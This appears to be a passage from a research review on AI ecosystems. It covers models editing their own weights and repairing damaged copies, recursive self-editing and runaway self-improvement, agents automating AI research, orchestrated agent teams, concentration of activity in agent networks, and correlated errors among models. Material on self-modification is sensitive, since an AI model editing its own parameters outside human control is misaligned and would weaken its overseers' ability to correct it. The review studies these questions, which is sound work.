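All the training methods so far leave the final adjustment of the parameters to an optimiser, a program that calculates many tiny changes. Frontier models had already edited the parameters of smaller models without an optimiser. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model edit its own parameters, also called weights. They used four models from the open-weight Qwen3.5 family, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters.

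Each session begins with a report on how the model fails at mathematics problems. The model can then write code to read or change its parameters, inspect its internal activity, or answer practice problems with and without the edit. It gets 20 of these practice runs. At the end of the main sessions, the software tests the edit on reserved problems, and the model decides whether to submit or withdraw it.

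A typical edit weakens one direction in the model's internal activity. If *W* is a block of parameters and *u* is a direction of length one, the edited block is

W′ = W − αuuᵀW

Setting α to 0.5 halves the block's contribution in that direction and leaves the others unchanged. The model has to find the direction associated with its failures.

The 27-billion-parameter model withdrew in five of its first eight main sessions. Its best edit raised accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Every session started from the original parameters, so this edit did not build on earlier ones, although Fan and colleagues describe accuracy as only rising over the eight sessions. The edit also made answers less likely to hit the length limit. On one problem, the original model had repeated a sentence 549 times without answering. Much of the gain may therefore come from fewer overlong answers, which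 is useful but different from learning new mathematics.

In a second test, Fan and colleagues overwrote a small part of a copy's parameters with noise, which left it able to solve almost nothing. The 27-billion-parameter model raised the copy's accuracy on mathematics problems from 0% to 33%. The copy also recovered 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks, which the model had not used to find the repair. Fan and colleagues call this self-repair, but an intact model chose the edits, so the experiment is closer to one system repairing another. A broken model with no working copy might not be able to repair itself.

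*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a related experiment, which applied the method to an agent that carries out household tasks in a text simulation. The agent works during "days" and, during "nights", studies its record and tries to edit its parameters. It tests each edit against its previous version and keeps the edit only if the improvement also holds on reserved tasks. Over four nights, the largest agent kept one edit. Its completion rate on unseen tasks then rose from 41.6% to 45.2%, again partly because fewer replies hit the length limit.

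The smaller models failed in both experiments:

| Parameters | Editing itself for mathematics | Repairing a damaged copy | Household agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | Made no edit | Made no edit | Could not do the tasks well enough to start |
| 4 billion | Withdrew its edits | Stayed at 0% | Found no edit that helped |
| 9 billion | Fell from 47.5% to 0% | Stayed at 0% | Edit failed the final test |
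| 27 billion | Rose from 57.2% to 63.8% in its best session | Rose from 0% to 33% | Rose from 41.6% to 45.2% |

This favours larger models, but anyone can download the largest one tested, and each of its most successful sessions took hours on a single chip. If the pattern holds elsewhere, the smallest models would need help from a larger one, though not necessarily from the strongest. Four sizes of one model family are too few to establish where the threshold lies or whether the ability keeps increasing beyond it.

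*Recursive Self-Editing* (Zhang and Li, 2026) tested whether a model's edits to itself could accumulate. In each of five generations, Qwen3.8-27B produced eight candidate edits, one per session. The system scored every candidate on 500 hidden problems and merged the one with the largest gain. The edited model then wrote the next generation of edits. Accuracy on these problems rose from 73.95% to 76.45%, with gains of 1.2, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7 percentage points in the first four generations and none in the fifth.

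Some of that increase is probably luck. If all eight candidates were useless and each was equally likely to score slightly above or below the current model, at least one would look like an improvement 99.6% of the time. The third generation's gain was only two more correct answers out of 2,000. On problems that played no part in the selection, accuracy rose by 1.45 points, from 76.30% to 77.75%, which is a better estimate of the real gain.

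Neither the size nor the order of the gains suggests a runaway process, but five generations with one model are too few to rule one out. A company that used this method could keep the edited parameters and would need no outside repairer, so parameter editing might reduce dependence between systems. However, the method requires access to the parameters, which users of closed models do not have.

### Research without a score

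In most of the experiments above, the researchers chose a score and the AI system tried to raise it. Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research questions that had no such score. They took two questions from unpublished papers, one about the personas that language models adopt and the other about detecting when a table of data differs from what a model was trained on. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

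They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The engineering had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with little human help. Their first hypotheses also resembled those of the original researchers. But the agents gave up good ideas after small, weak tests, and drew broad conclusions from the failures. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five.

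The agents could also consult AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that human experts later identified. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. Both agents stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

A second run of the data question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software had similar problems, so the first harness was probably not the only cause. Two questions are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they might have preferred their own approaches. Some of the lead researchers were publicly sceptical of runaway self-improvement, which Kirgis and colleagues disclose as a possible bias.

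Their result is compatible with Chen's. Chen's agents got feedback after every half-hour of training on whether an idea had worked, whereas Kirgis's agents had to decide what would count as success and when to abandon a plan. If frontier development depends on that kind of judgement, developers still need skilled people, who can move to a rival. But Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much of the work at leading companies requires such judgement. A developer might still gain a lot from agents that can only raise scores.

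In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings behind this index, so it will be too high if they overestimate Claude's contribution. Outsiders cannot repeat the measurement without access to the same internal work. A rising index is consistent with a rejected paper, since supervised work inside a company includes many tasks that are much easier to define than an open research question.

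There are other reasons to be careful with evidence that a developer collects about itself. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the risks of automated research and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. The problems included the size and wording of a staff survey. That review predates the index and does not assess it. Producing more work is also only part of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

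The index covers one company's use of its own models, so it cannot show whether Anthropic is pulling ahead of its rivals. But unequal access to models could help a developer pull ahead. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Anthropic's strongest model on their research questions because of the limits on Fable 5's abilities in AI research. If a developer keeps its best research model for itself and sells a restricted version, it can upgrade its own systems with help that its customers cannot buy.

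## Experiments on which AI systems direct the others

Experiments on AI systems directing others are more relevant to centralisation than experiments on repair, because an orchestrator has to be present for as long as its subagents work, while a repair can outlast the system that made it. Some of these experiments compare a team that has an appointed leader with a single agent or a group of equals. Others start without a leader and measure whether some agents become more prominent than the rest.

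### Teams with an appointed leader

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising AI agents. In the first, a single agent does the whole task. In the second, independent agents work separately, and a final step combines their answers. In the third, agents exchange messages as peers. The fourth is a centralised team, in which an orchestrator assigns parts of the task to subagents and checks their results. The fifth is a hybrid team, which also has an orchestrator but lets the subagents talk to each other.

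The experiments covered 260 combinations of arrangement, model and benchmark, with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks tested web research, financial analysis, office work, software repair, command-line tasks and planning in a game. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computation limit, so a team could not do better just by using more computation.

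The results depended heavily on the task. In financial analysis, a centralised team scored 80.8% higher than a single agent, which would raise a score of 40% to about 72%. In web research, a team of peers scored 9.2% higher than the single agent. In the planning game, every kind of team scored lower than the single agent, by 39% to 70%.

A financial question often splits into parts that several agents can research at once. In the game, each step depends on the one before, so dividing the work mostly adds handovers. At each handover, one agent has to compress what it knows into a message for another, and details get lost. With a fixed computing budget, the messages also leave each agent with less for its own part.

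Kim and colleagues also estimated when extra agents stop helping. In standardised units, adding agents has a small positive effect (0.040), but the effect falls as the single agent's own score rises (−0.236). The two cancel when a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks, so a team should help below that level and do harm above it. If this is right, orchestrators become less useful on any fixed set of tasks as models improve, which would work against centralisation. However, users might respond by giving agents larger tasks.

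The threshold is uncertain. Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, point out that the second estimate is no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounts for similarities among related results. Kim and colleagues also checked the rule on 16 combinations of model and benchmark, and it predicted the right direction in 15. But each combination had only 20 tasks, and the check compared the single agent with whichever of four teams did best. If all five were equally good, one of the teams would still come first 80% of the time by luck. The check therefore made predicted gains easy to confirm and predicted losses harder to confirm.

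### The orchestrator as a checkpoint

Kim and colleagues found that independent agents amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for centralised teams. They attribute the difference to the orchestrator, which can catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

A simple model in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) helps to explain this. Suppose that *n* workers each make an error with probability *p*, that the orchestrator catches a share *d* of the errors, and that one surviving error spoils the result. The team then fails with probability

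1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ

With five workers and a 2% error rate for each, the team fails 9.6% of the time if nobody checks the work. If the orchestrator catches three quarters of the errors, this drops to 2.5%. A catch rate of about three quarters would also account for the ratio between 17.2 and 4.4. The match is loose, though, because the model cannot amplify failures by more than the number of workers. A factor of 17.2 would need at least 18 workers. Kim and colleagues also measure something different, since they count errors in the record of the agents' work and not failed tasks.

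The model assumes that the orchestrator makes no mistakes of its own. If the orchestrator misunderstood the task 5% of the time, the failure rate in the example would rise from 2.5% to about 7%, and better workers could not bring it below 5%. A checkpoint therefore reduces the harm from workers' mistakes but makes the team more vulnerable to the orchestrator's.

### What coordination costs

Without a limit, teams of agents use far more computing power than single agents. *The Harness Effect* (2026) cites Anthropic's measurement that a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. Token use also accounted for about 80% of the variation in performance on Anthropic's research evaluation. Much of a team's apparent advantage may therefore come from using more tokens rather than from how it divides the work.

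Another problem for groups of equals is that the cost of debate grows more than proportionally with the number of agents and rounds, as the survey *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes. If ten peers each read the other nine's answers, they read 90 answers per round, whereas an orchestrator with ten subagents needs only ten assignments and ten reports. With 100 peers, the total rises to 9,900 answers, compared with 200 messages for an orchestrator with 100 subagents. This is a reason to expect large groups to centralise even if the orchestrator is no more capable than the rest, although a single orchestrator may struggle to use 100 reports.

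### Tests with equal budgets

In two tests, orchestration still outperformed a single agent that could use about as much computation. In *Decoupled Multi-Agent Orchestration* (2026), a trained orchestrator scored an average of 51.5 across eight benchmarks. The best single agent scored 39.2, or 42.4 when it could revise its answer three times, which raised its token use to a level similar to the orchestrator's. The extra tokens explain only about a quarter of the orchestrator's advantage.

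*SwarmBench* (2026) compared Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 as an orchestrator with helpers against the same model as a single agent that kept revising until it had spent the same amount of money. The orchestrated team did better on three of four tasks. But its helpers could have different strengths, so part of the gain may come from access to other models.

Yang and Shi got the opposite result in customer service. They compared a team of three agents with a single agent, all running on the same model, in about 7,950 simulated conversations with airline, retail and telecom customers. A language model played the customer. In the team, only an orchestrator spoke to the customer, only a database agent could look up or change records, and a third agent advised on company policy.

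The team scored 28 percentage points lower on average. It did worse in 12 of the 13 combinations of model and industry that passed basic technical checks, and about as well in the other one. It also did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to records, although preventing these was the main reason to divide the work.

Part of the loss came from the token budget. Each team could use four times as many tokens as a fairly long single-agent conversation, and many ran out. With Google's Gemini 3 Flash on telecom problems, success fell from 91.3% for the single agent to 10.7% for the team, and 68% of the team's conversations ended because they ran out of tokens. Yang and Shi also tested teams without the limit in settings where the single agent was weak. The team at best matched the single agent, using 5.5 times as many tokens. They did not remove the limit in settings where the single agent was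 strong and the losses were greatest.

Another part came from a design flaw. The orchestrator wrote orders without seeing the definitions of the database agent's tools. Only about 25% of its orders to change a record went through exactly as written, and some named tools that did not exist. In a small trial, showing the orchestrator the definitions raised that share to 72%, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the full experiment. Their result is strong evidence against this particular team, but weaker evidence against orchestration in general.

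Yang and Shi had also hoped to test the 45% rule. A team's gain is its score minus the single agent's, so when the single agent gets lucky, the measured gain shrinks. This makes strong agents seem to benefit less from teams even if ability makes no difference. Yang and Shi avoided this bias by judging each model's ability from its results in the other two industries. With that correction, their data could neither confirm nor rule out that gains shrink as models improve.

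The results of the three tests are compatible. Customer service is a single conversation in which each reply depends on the last, much like the planning game, and the orchestrator that did best had been trained for the job. Orchestration seems to help when the work is easy to divide. This suggests that it will centralise some kinds of work and leave others to single agents.

### Which part of the team matters most

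An orchestrator would have a strong position in an ecosystem if its own quality mattered a lot and its subagents were interchangeable. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) gives some support for this. It varied the size of the orchestrator and of the subagents on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require research and tools. When an orchestrator with 8 billion parameters could reason before acting, making its subagents almost 20 times larger hardly changed the team's score, which was 23.0 with subagents of 1.7 billion parameters, 23.0 with 8 billion and 23.6 with 32 billion.

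But a larger orchestrator did not help much either. A team with a 32-billion-parameter orchestrator and the largest subagents again scored 23.6. Letting the orchestrator reason mattered more than its size. If that is typical, many suppliers could provide an adequate orchestrator, and a customer would have little reason to depend on a single supplier. However, the scores are low, and subagent size might matter more on tasks where the subtasks are difficult.

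An orchestrator can also influence which other models people use. In *AOrchestra* (2026), the orchestrator delegates a task one subtask at a time, creating a new subagent for each and choosing its instructions, context, tools and underlying model. If thousands of companies used the same orchestrator and it usually chose the same model, that model's share would grow without any company selecting it. Centralisation of direction could then lead to consolidation among the models that do the work, though none of these experiments measured whether it does.

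### How activity attracts more activity

Leaders can also emerge in groups that start without one. The usual explanation is preferential attachment, in which whatever already has more connections or activity attracts a larger share of new connections or activity. For example, a much-cited paper gets more citations partly because more people come across it.

For AI agents that work on a shared problem, the unit is often a claim, meaning an intermediate result such as a proposed solution or a criticism. Let *x*ᵢ be the amount of activity that claim *i* has already attracted. The chance that an agent picks claim *i* to work on next is

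P(i) = xᵢ^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β + …)

The exponent β (beta) sets how strongly past activity counts. If two claims have activities of 9 and 1, the busier one has 90% of the activity so far.

| β | Chance that an agent picks the busier claim | Likely effect on its 90% share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | Falls |
| 0.16 | 59% | Falls |
| 1 | 90% | Stays the same |
| 2 | About 99% | Rises |

At β = 2, the calculation is 81/(81 + 1). The last column compares the chance of the next pick with the share so far. When β is between 0 and 1, the busier claim still attracts more than half of the new activity, but less than its current share. When β is above 1, its share tends to grow until it has almost everything. The growth models have the same threshold, since a small lead in capability widens by itself only if φ is above 1.

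### Identical agents

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, looked for this process in groups of 8 to 512 agents. Every agent in a group used the same model, basic instructions and tools. The tasks came from benchmarks of question answering, reasoning, coding and planning, and larger groups got more tasks. Agents could delegate work, revise a claim, contradict it, or merge several claims into one. Venkatesh and Cui recorded over 1.5 million of these interactions across about 98,000 runs.

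Activity became more concentrated as the groups grew. The table gives the results, with the effective number of agents calculated from the reported ratios.

| Agents | Share of activity by the busiest tenth | Gini coefficient | Effective number of agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 17% | 0.20 | 7 |
| 32 | 21% | 0.25 | 26 |
| 128 | 23% | 0.31 | 93 |
| 512 | 29% | 0.39 | 328 |

If all agents participated equally, the busiest tenth would account for 10% of the activity. Venkatesh and Cui report that its share rose as much as 24 percentage points above this, but the 29% in the table is 19 points above. The difference may come from whether they counted inactive agents.

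The agents were identical, so the concentration did not come from differences in ability. This is the most important result for AI ecosystems because it means that a system can become prominent without being better than the others. However, the concentration was mild. Even in the largest groups, activity was spread as widely as if 328 agents had contributed equally, far more than one leader or a few.

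Some of this concentration would happen by chance. If 512 agents carried out an average of five actions each, distributed at random, the busiest tenth would account for about 18% of the actions. The rise in that share from 17% to 29% as groups grew is therefore better evidence of a real process than the gap between 29% and the 10% expected if all agents were equally active.

Preferential attachment was present but weak. Venkatesh and Cui estimated β at 0.07 to 0.16, depending on the model. At 0.16, agents would pick the busier claim in the example about 59% of the time, and its 90% share would shrink. An exponent this low cannot by itself produce a runaway leader among a fixed set of claims, though a lead could still last through these runs, which had only 20 steps each.

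The layout of the group also had a large effect. The busiest tenth of agents did 32% of the work in a star, where messages pass through a central agent, compared with 17% in a chain, where agents pass work along a line. The star builds in some inequality, as does another layout that sent agents to the peers with the best reputations. But the share was also 32% when every agent could contact every other, so work could concentrate this much without a built-in centre. In groups with a fixed hierarchy, the share was 21%. These groups also solved the most tasks (53%, compared with 48% when every agent could contact every other).

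Larger groups were also worse at combining their work. Small groups with short chains of activity made about one merge for every five steps that opened new lines of work, compared with one for every fourteen in the largest chains among 512 agents. About 68% of the runs with the most intense activity failed. That alone doesn't show that poor integration caused the failures, because hard problems could lead to both more argument and more failure.

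Venkatesh and Cui therefore tested software that intervened when disagreement outgrew merging by a set amount. It paused new lines of work, combined the latest results into one claim and sent that claim to the agents working on the problem. Success rose by about 2% to 12%, with the largest gains in planning tasks where agents had many contacts. The intervention also reduced the busiest agents' share of the work. A group can thus centralise how it combines results without giving any one agent more work.

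### Stronger and weaker agents

Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs*, asked which agents become central when the agents in a network differ. Each network contained two types of agent that differed in model, role or both. They describe a testbed of 100 agents, but their default settings start with four agents and add one in about half of the 100 steps, which would give about 54.

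Each agent held one of five pieces of evidence needed to answer a question. At each step, some agents wrote a short pitch to persuade others to work with them. The receiving agent accepted or refused, and decided how many tokens, how many extra rounds of discussion and how much reasoning to grant. Zhang and Krishnamurthy measured the influence of each type of agent by dividing its outgoing by its incoming communication.

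When the two types differed only in their model, the type with the stronger model usually became more central. This happened with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and with a large and a small model from Meta's Llama family. Proprietary models generally became more central than open-weight models from other developers.

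An agent's role could outweigh the strength of its model. Explainers became more central than verifiers, and agents arguing for an answer became more central than those arguing against it. This generally happened when both roles used the same model, and even when the more central role used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the other used the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash. Zhang and Krishnamurthy call this a glass-ceiling effect, after the invisible barriers that keep qualified people out of senior positions. Their measure may exaggerate the effect, because an explainer's job is largely to send information and a verifier's is to receive it.

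Their procedure also builds in some concentration. An administrator program chooses which agents meet, and it picks a type more often if that type has already communicated more. The chance that it picks type R to receive a pitch is

(C_R + 1.5 × N_R) / (C + 1.5 × N)

*C* is all incoming communication so far, *N* is the number of agents, and C_R and N_R are the same quantities for type R alone. After 100 steps, *C* is 300. If there are 54 agents, half of them type R, and type R has received 70% of the communication, the administrator picks type R 66% of the time. With equal exposure, it would pick type R 50% of the time.

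The built-in rule affects the size of the gap more than its direction. Both types start with two agents and no connections, so a type that repeatedly comes out ahead must get its first advantage from the agents' decisions. Because 66% is less than 70%, exposure alone would let the lead shrink. Zhang and Krishnamurthy's mathematical model likewise predicts that, under certain conditions, each type's share settles at a fixed level instead of continuing to grow. They compared their networks with a random one, which does not separate the effect of exposure from that of the agents' choices. Running the same procedure with equal exposure could show how much those choices contribute.

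The agents could also see each other's model names. A receiving agent might therefore have favoured GPT-4.1 over GPT-4.1 mini for its name rather than for a better pitch. If so, a model's reputation could help it become central in networks of other developers' agents. Hiding the names would test whether they influenced the choice.

Zhang and Krishnamurthy tested how centrality affects accuracy by freezing the finished networks and letting the agents exchange information for five rounds on each of 50 questions. Correct answers spread and false claims became rarer when the more reliable type of agent was central, and the reverse happened when the less reliable type was central. False claims that began with a central agent reached more of the network than those that began at the edge, which often stayed there.

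They then weakened communication from the more central type of agent to the other. Accuracy rose modestly where the central type was the less reliable of the two and fell where it was the more reliable. They conclude that designers should strengthen preferential attachment when it favours capable agents. However, the experiment showed only that weakening a useful hierarchy can lower accuracy, and did not test whether strengthening one would raise it.

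All the agents in these accuracy tests ran on Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the types differed in role but not in model strength. The tests therefore do not show how accuracy changes when a weaker model becomes central. They do suggest that accuracy depends more on which type of agent is central than on whether the network has a central agent at all. A repair agent at the centre of a network could spread fixes quickly, whether they are good or bad.

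### Older models and current ones

None of these studies used the strongest models now available. Venkatesh and Cui relied mainly on GPT-4o mini and repeated their analysis with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, all from 2024. Their agents could take in only 4,000 tokens at a time, so they may have returned to busy claims because little else fit within that limit. Yang and Shi used small or inexpensive models, such as GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash.

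Activity might be more concentrated when agents run on stronger models. Venkatesh and Cui tested four models, and the busiest tenth of agents did 14% of the work with the weakest model and 25% with GPT-4o mini, which solved the most tasks. But four old models are too few to predict whether this trend will continue. Developers have also begun to train models to work in groups, as OpenAI reportedly does, and such models may delegate and merge in ways that these agents did not.

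The communication counts should carry over best to newer models, because ten peers that each read the others' answers have 90 answers to read whichever model they use. The 45% threshold and the values of β were measured on particular models with particular instructions, so researchers would have to measure them again for each new generation.

### Being central and being in charge

An agent can be busy or central without having authority over the others. In Venkatesh and Cui's networks, the busiest agents had no special power to give orders, and other agents could contradict them. Nothing carried over between runs, so prominence in one run gave an agent no advantage in the next. In Zhang and Krishnamurthy's networks, an agent became influential only because others agreed to listen. Neither study removed the most prominent agents to see whether others took their place, which would have been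 a direct test of dependence.

An agent can also have authority while doing very little. Suppose six subagents make 300 changes to a company's software, and a reviewer agent then approves or rejects the whole batch. Ranking the agents by activity would put the reviewer last, because it took only one of the 301 actions, even though no change reaches customers without its approval.

Even formal authority does not guarantee control. Yang and Shi's orchestrator was the only agent that could order a change to a customer's records, but 41% of its orders were refused or diverted. To find out which system directs the others, researchers need to know what each system is permitted to do, whether the others comply, and what happens when it is absent, none of which can be learned by counting messages.

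## What is lost when AI systems are alike

Even without an orchestrator, many users can end up depending on AI systems with the same strengths and weaknesses. These systems may come from different companies and never exchange a message, yet make the same mistakes. This is a monoculture, in which many decisions depend on the same model or on models that err alike. The most direct loss is that one system no longer catches another's errors.

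### Voting with shared errors

Suppose three models answer yes-or-no questions and a company takes the majority answer. Each model is wrong on 10% of the questions, and the vote is wrong whenever at least two of them are. If their errors are independent, the chance of this is

3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

or 2.8%. If the errors always coincide, the vote is wrong 10% of the time and the company gains nothing from the extra models. If the models share a common source of error half the time and err independently the rest of the time, the result is halfway between, at 6.4%.

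| Models voting | Independent errors | Common source half the time | Errors always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 6.4% | 10% |
| 9 | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

In the middle column, the error rate never falls below 5%, however many models are added. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that a similar floor exists when a hidden factor influences every model's errors.

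The correlation between two models' errors, written ρ (rho), is 0 if they err independently and 1 if they always err together. The effective number of independent voters among *n* models is then

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

If models draw on a common source half the time, ρ is 0.5, so three models are worth 1.5 independent ones, and even a thousand are worth slightly less than 2. This count of independent models differs from the effective number of systems, which depends on how much people use each one.

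Voting works better when a question has many possible wrong answers. If four of ten models are right and the other six give six different wrong answers, the right answer still gets the most votes. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) notes that voting can therefore succeed despite substantial correlation. Voting fails if the models that are wrong agree with one another.

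### How often current models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models that both get a multiple-choice question wrong choose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on the public Helm leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on the public Hugging Face leaderboard, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13%.

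On the Hugging Face leaderboard, agreement was about 8 percentage points higher when two models had the same base architecture and 7 points higher when they came from the same company. Kim and colleagues also found similar pairs with no public link that they knew of. In one such pair, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. Anyone counting developers would have treated these as two independent systems.

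Several studies from 2026 found the same pattern in other kinds of work. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If they had erred independently, this would be expected on fewer than one item. Together they were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, but would have been right about 94% of the time if their errors had been independent. Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings.

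*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered legal questions wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. Differences between the questions may explain part of this gap, because the figures for people come from separate research and surprising events can make all careful forecasters wrong in the same direction.

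Attackers can also exploit errors that models share. Coding models sometimes recommend software packages that do not exist. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026), five frontier models all invented the same 104 package names. If the package registry lets an attacker register one of those names, a single malicious package could reach users of all five models.

### Whether more accurate models err more alike

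Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to agree more often on wrong answers, even when the models came from different companies. When both models in a pair were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 5 percentage points more often on the Hugging Face leaderboard and 14 points more often on HELM.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports a larger difference with newer models. Each model had to pick the better of two responses in 400 cases.

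| Group | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number of voters | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models and the five open-weight ones | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Although the three frontier models in the second row come from different companies, they are equivalent to only 1.4 independent voters. They make far fewer mistakes than the small models, both separately and together, but they share a larger proportion of the mistakes they do make.

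At least one paper is an exception. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared models on 62 tasks. The errors of the two best performers, Claude and Gemini, had a correlation of only 0.12, while the average among the weaker models was 0.90. This correlation measures whether two models do badly on the same tasks, which they can do without giving the same wrong answers.

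Models can also fail together simply because some questions are hard. Suppose each of three models gets every easy question right and independently misses 20% of the hard ones. If half of the questions are hard, each model errs on 10% overall, but a majority vote errs on 5.2%, compared with 2.8% if the models' errors were independent across all questions. Adding models reduces these errors, unlike errors from a common source, and a majority vote of nine such models would err on only about 1%.

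In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the data from both leaderboards with a statistical model that accounts for how hard each question is. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and some correlations became slightly negative. But they had to estimate difficulty from the AI models' own results, so a blind spot shared by every model would look like a set of hard questions. OpenAI's models, for example, did not seem unusually alike until the analysis included models from other companies. Jo and colleagues conclude that the data cannot show which explanation is right.

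Measuring difficulty another way partly avoids this problem. Kohli measured it by disagreement among 100 people, which explained at most about a third of the gap between the vote and independent voting. Hossain and colleagues measured it by the errors of the open-weight models, and the average correlation between frontier models stayed at about 0.47. Both results suggest that current models share weaknesses that ordinary difficulty doesn't explain.

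Mistakes in the answer key could still exaggerate the overlap among the best models, because every model that gives the true answer is then marked wrong on the same question. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the reference answers at random and found little effect on the results for the open-weight models. But those models were already wrong on more than a third of the questions. The three frontier models were wrong on only about 8%, so even a few bad reference answers could account for many of the errors they share.

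### How a more accurate shared algorithm can make decisions worse

In 2021, Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed that collective decisions can get worse when everyone adopts the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the ones it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) describes the model, in which two firms hire one person each, in random order, and each firm uses either its own algorithm or a more accurate shared one. Under certain conditions, both firms prefer the shared algorithm, but they would hire better people on average if each used its own.

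A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one of three candidates is outstanding and the other two are ordinary. The shared algorithm ranks the outstanding candidate first 80% of the time, second 10% and third 10%. Each firm's own algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%, and the two firms' algorithms make independent errors.

If both firms use the shared algorithm, they hire its top two candidates and miss the outstanding one 10% of the time. If each uses its own, the firm that hires first misses the outstanding candidate 30% of the time. When that happens, the other firm chooses between that candidate and an ordinary one, and gets it wrong 22.5% of the time. Both firms miss the outstanding candidate only 6.75% of the time.

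Neither firm has a reason to keep its own algorithm, as its chances of hiring the outstanding candidate show:

| This firm's choice | Other firm uses its own algorithm | Other firm uses the shared one |
|---|---|---|
| Its own algorithm | 46.6% | 42.8% |
| The shared algorithm | 52.8% | 45.0% |

Each firm does better by switching to the shared algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both switch, each firm's chance falls from 46.6% to 45.0%. Consolidation can therefore happen without pressure from a dominant supplier, and no customer can gain by switching back alone.

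### The defence of monoculture

Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that monoculture is less harmful than its critics suppose. They discuss objections about exclusion, agency and information, mostly as they apply to hiring.

The exclusion objection is that if every employer uses the same algorithm, they will all reject the same people. Hedden and Raghavan reply that the number of jobs stays the same. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will not get one under either system. With separate algorithms, someone could come second on every list and still not get a job. Whether a shared algorithm is more likely to exclude a whole social group depends on which biases the available algorithms have. Discrimination may also be easier to find when there is only one algorithm to examine.

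A simulation by Kim and colleagues seems to support the critics. Each of 20 firms used a different language model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview at all. If the firms had chosen at random, about 0.3% would have got none. But each firm offered a fixed number of interviews regardless of what the other firms did, and the 20% figure measures interviews rather than jobs. When every firm had one job to fill and all used the same model, the applicants who were hired got jobs at firms they liked better than when the firms used different models.

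The reply depends on places being limited, as Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge. If ten banks use the same model to detect fraud, a customer it wrongly flags could lose access to all ten, and nobody else gains an account as a result. The exclusion objection is much stronger in such cases.

One version of the agency objection is that a shared algorithm might give people too little control, because a rejected applicant gets no fresh assessment elsewhere. Another is that it might give them too much, because everyone can learn to game a single test. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm would respond to new qualifications, and that separate algorithms favour people with the time and money to apply widely. In the hiring simulation, making 30 applications instead of one multiplied an applicant's chances by about seven when firms chose at random, but only by about two when they used the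 same model. An algorithm that averages many different assessments would also be hard to game.

Hedden and Raghavan accept much of the information objection. Different algorithms detect different things, so together they can identify good candidates that any one of them would miss. They also explore more. If users of a shared algorithm always choose the option with the best record so far, and the better of two options happens to perform badly at first, everyone may abandon it for good. With several groups that learn separately, at least one is likely to persist with it. Hedden and Raghavan prove that, over a long enough period, a shared algorithm of this kind is more likely than separate ones to leave society choosing the wrong option.

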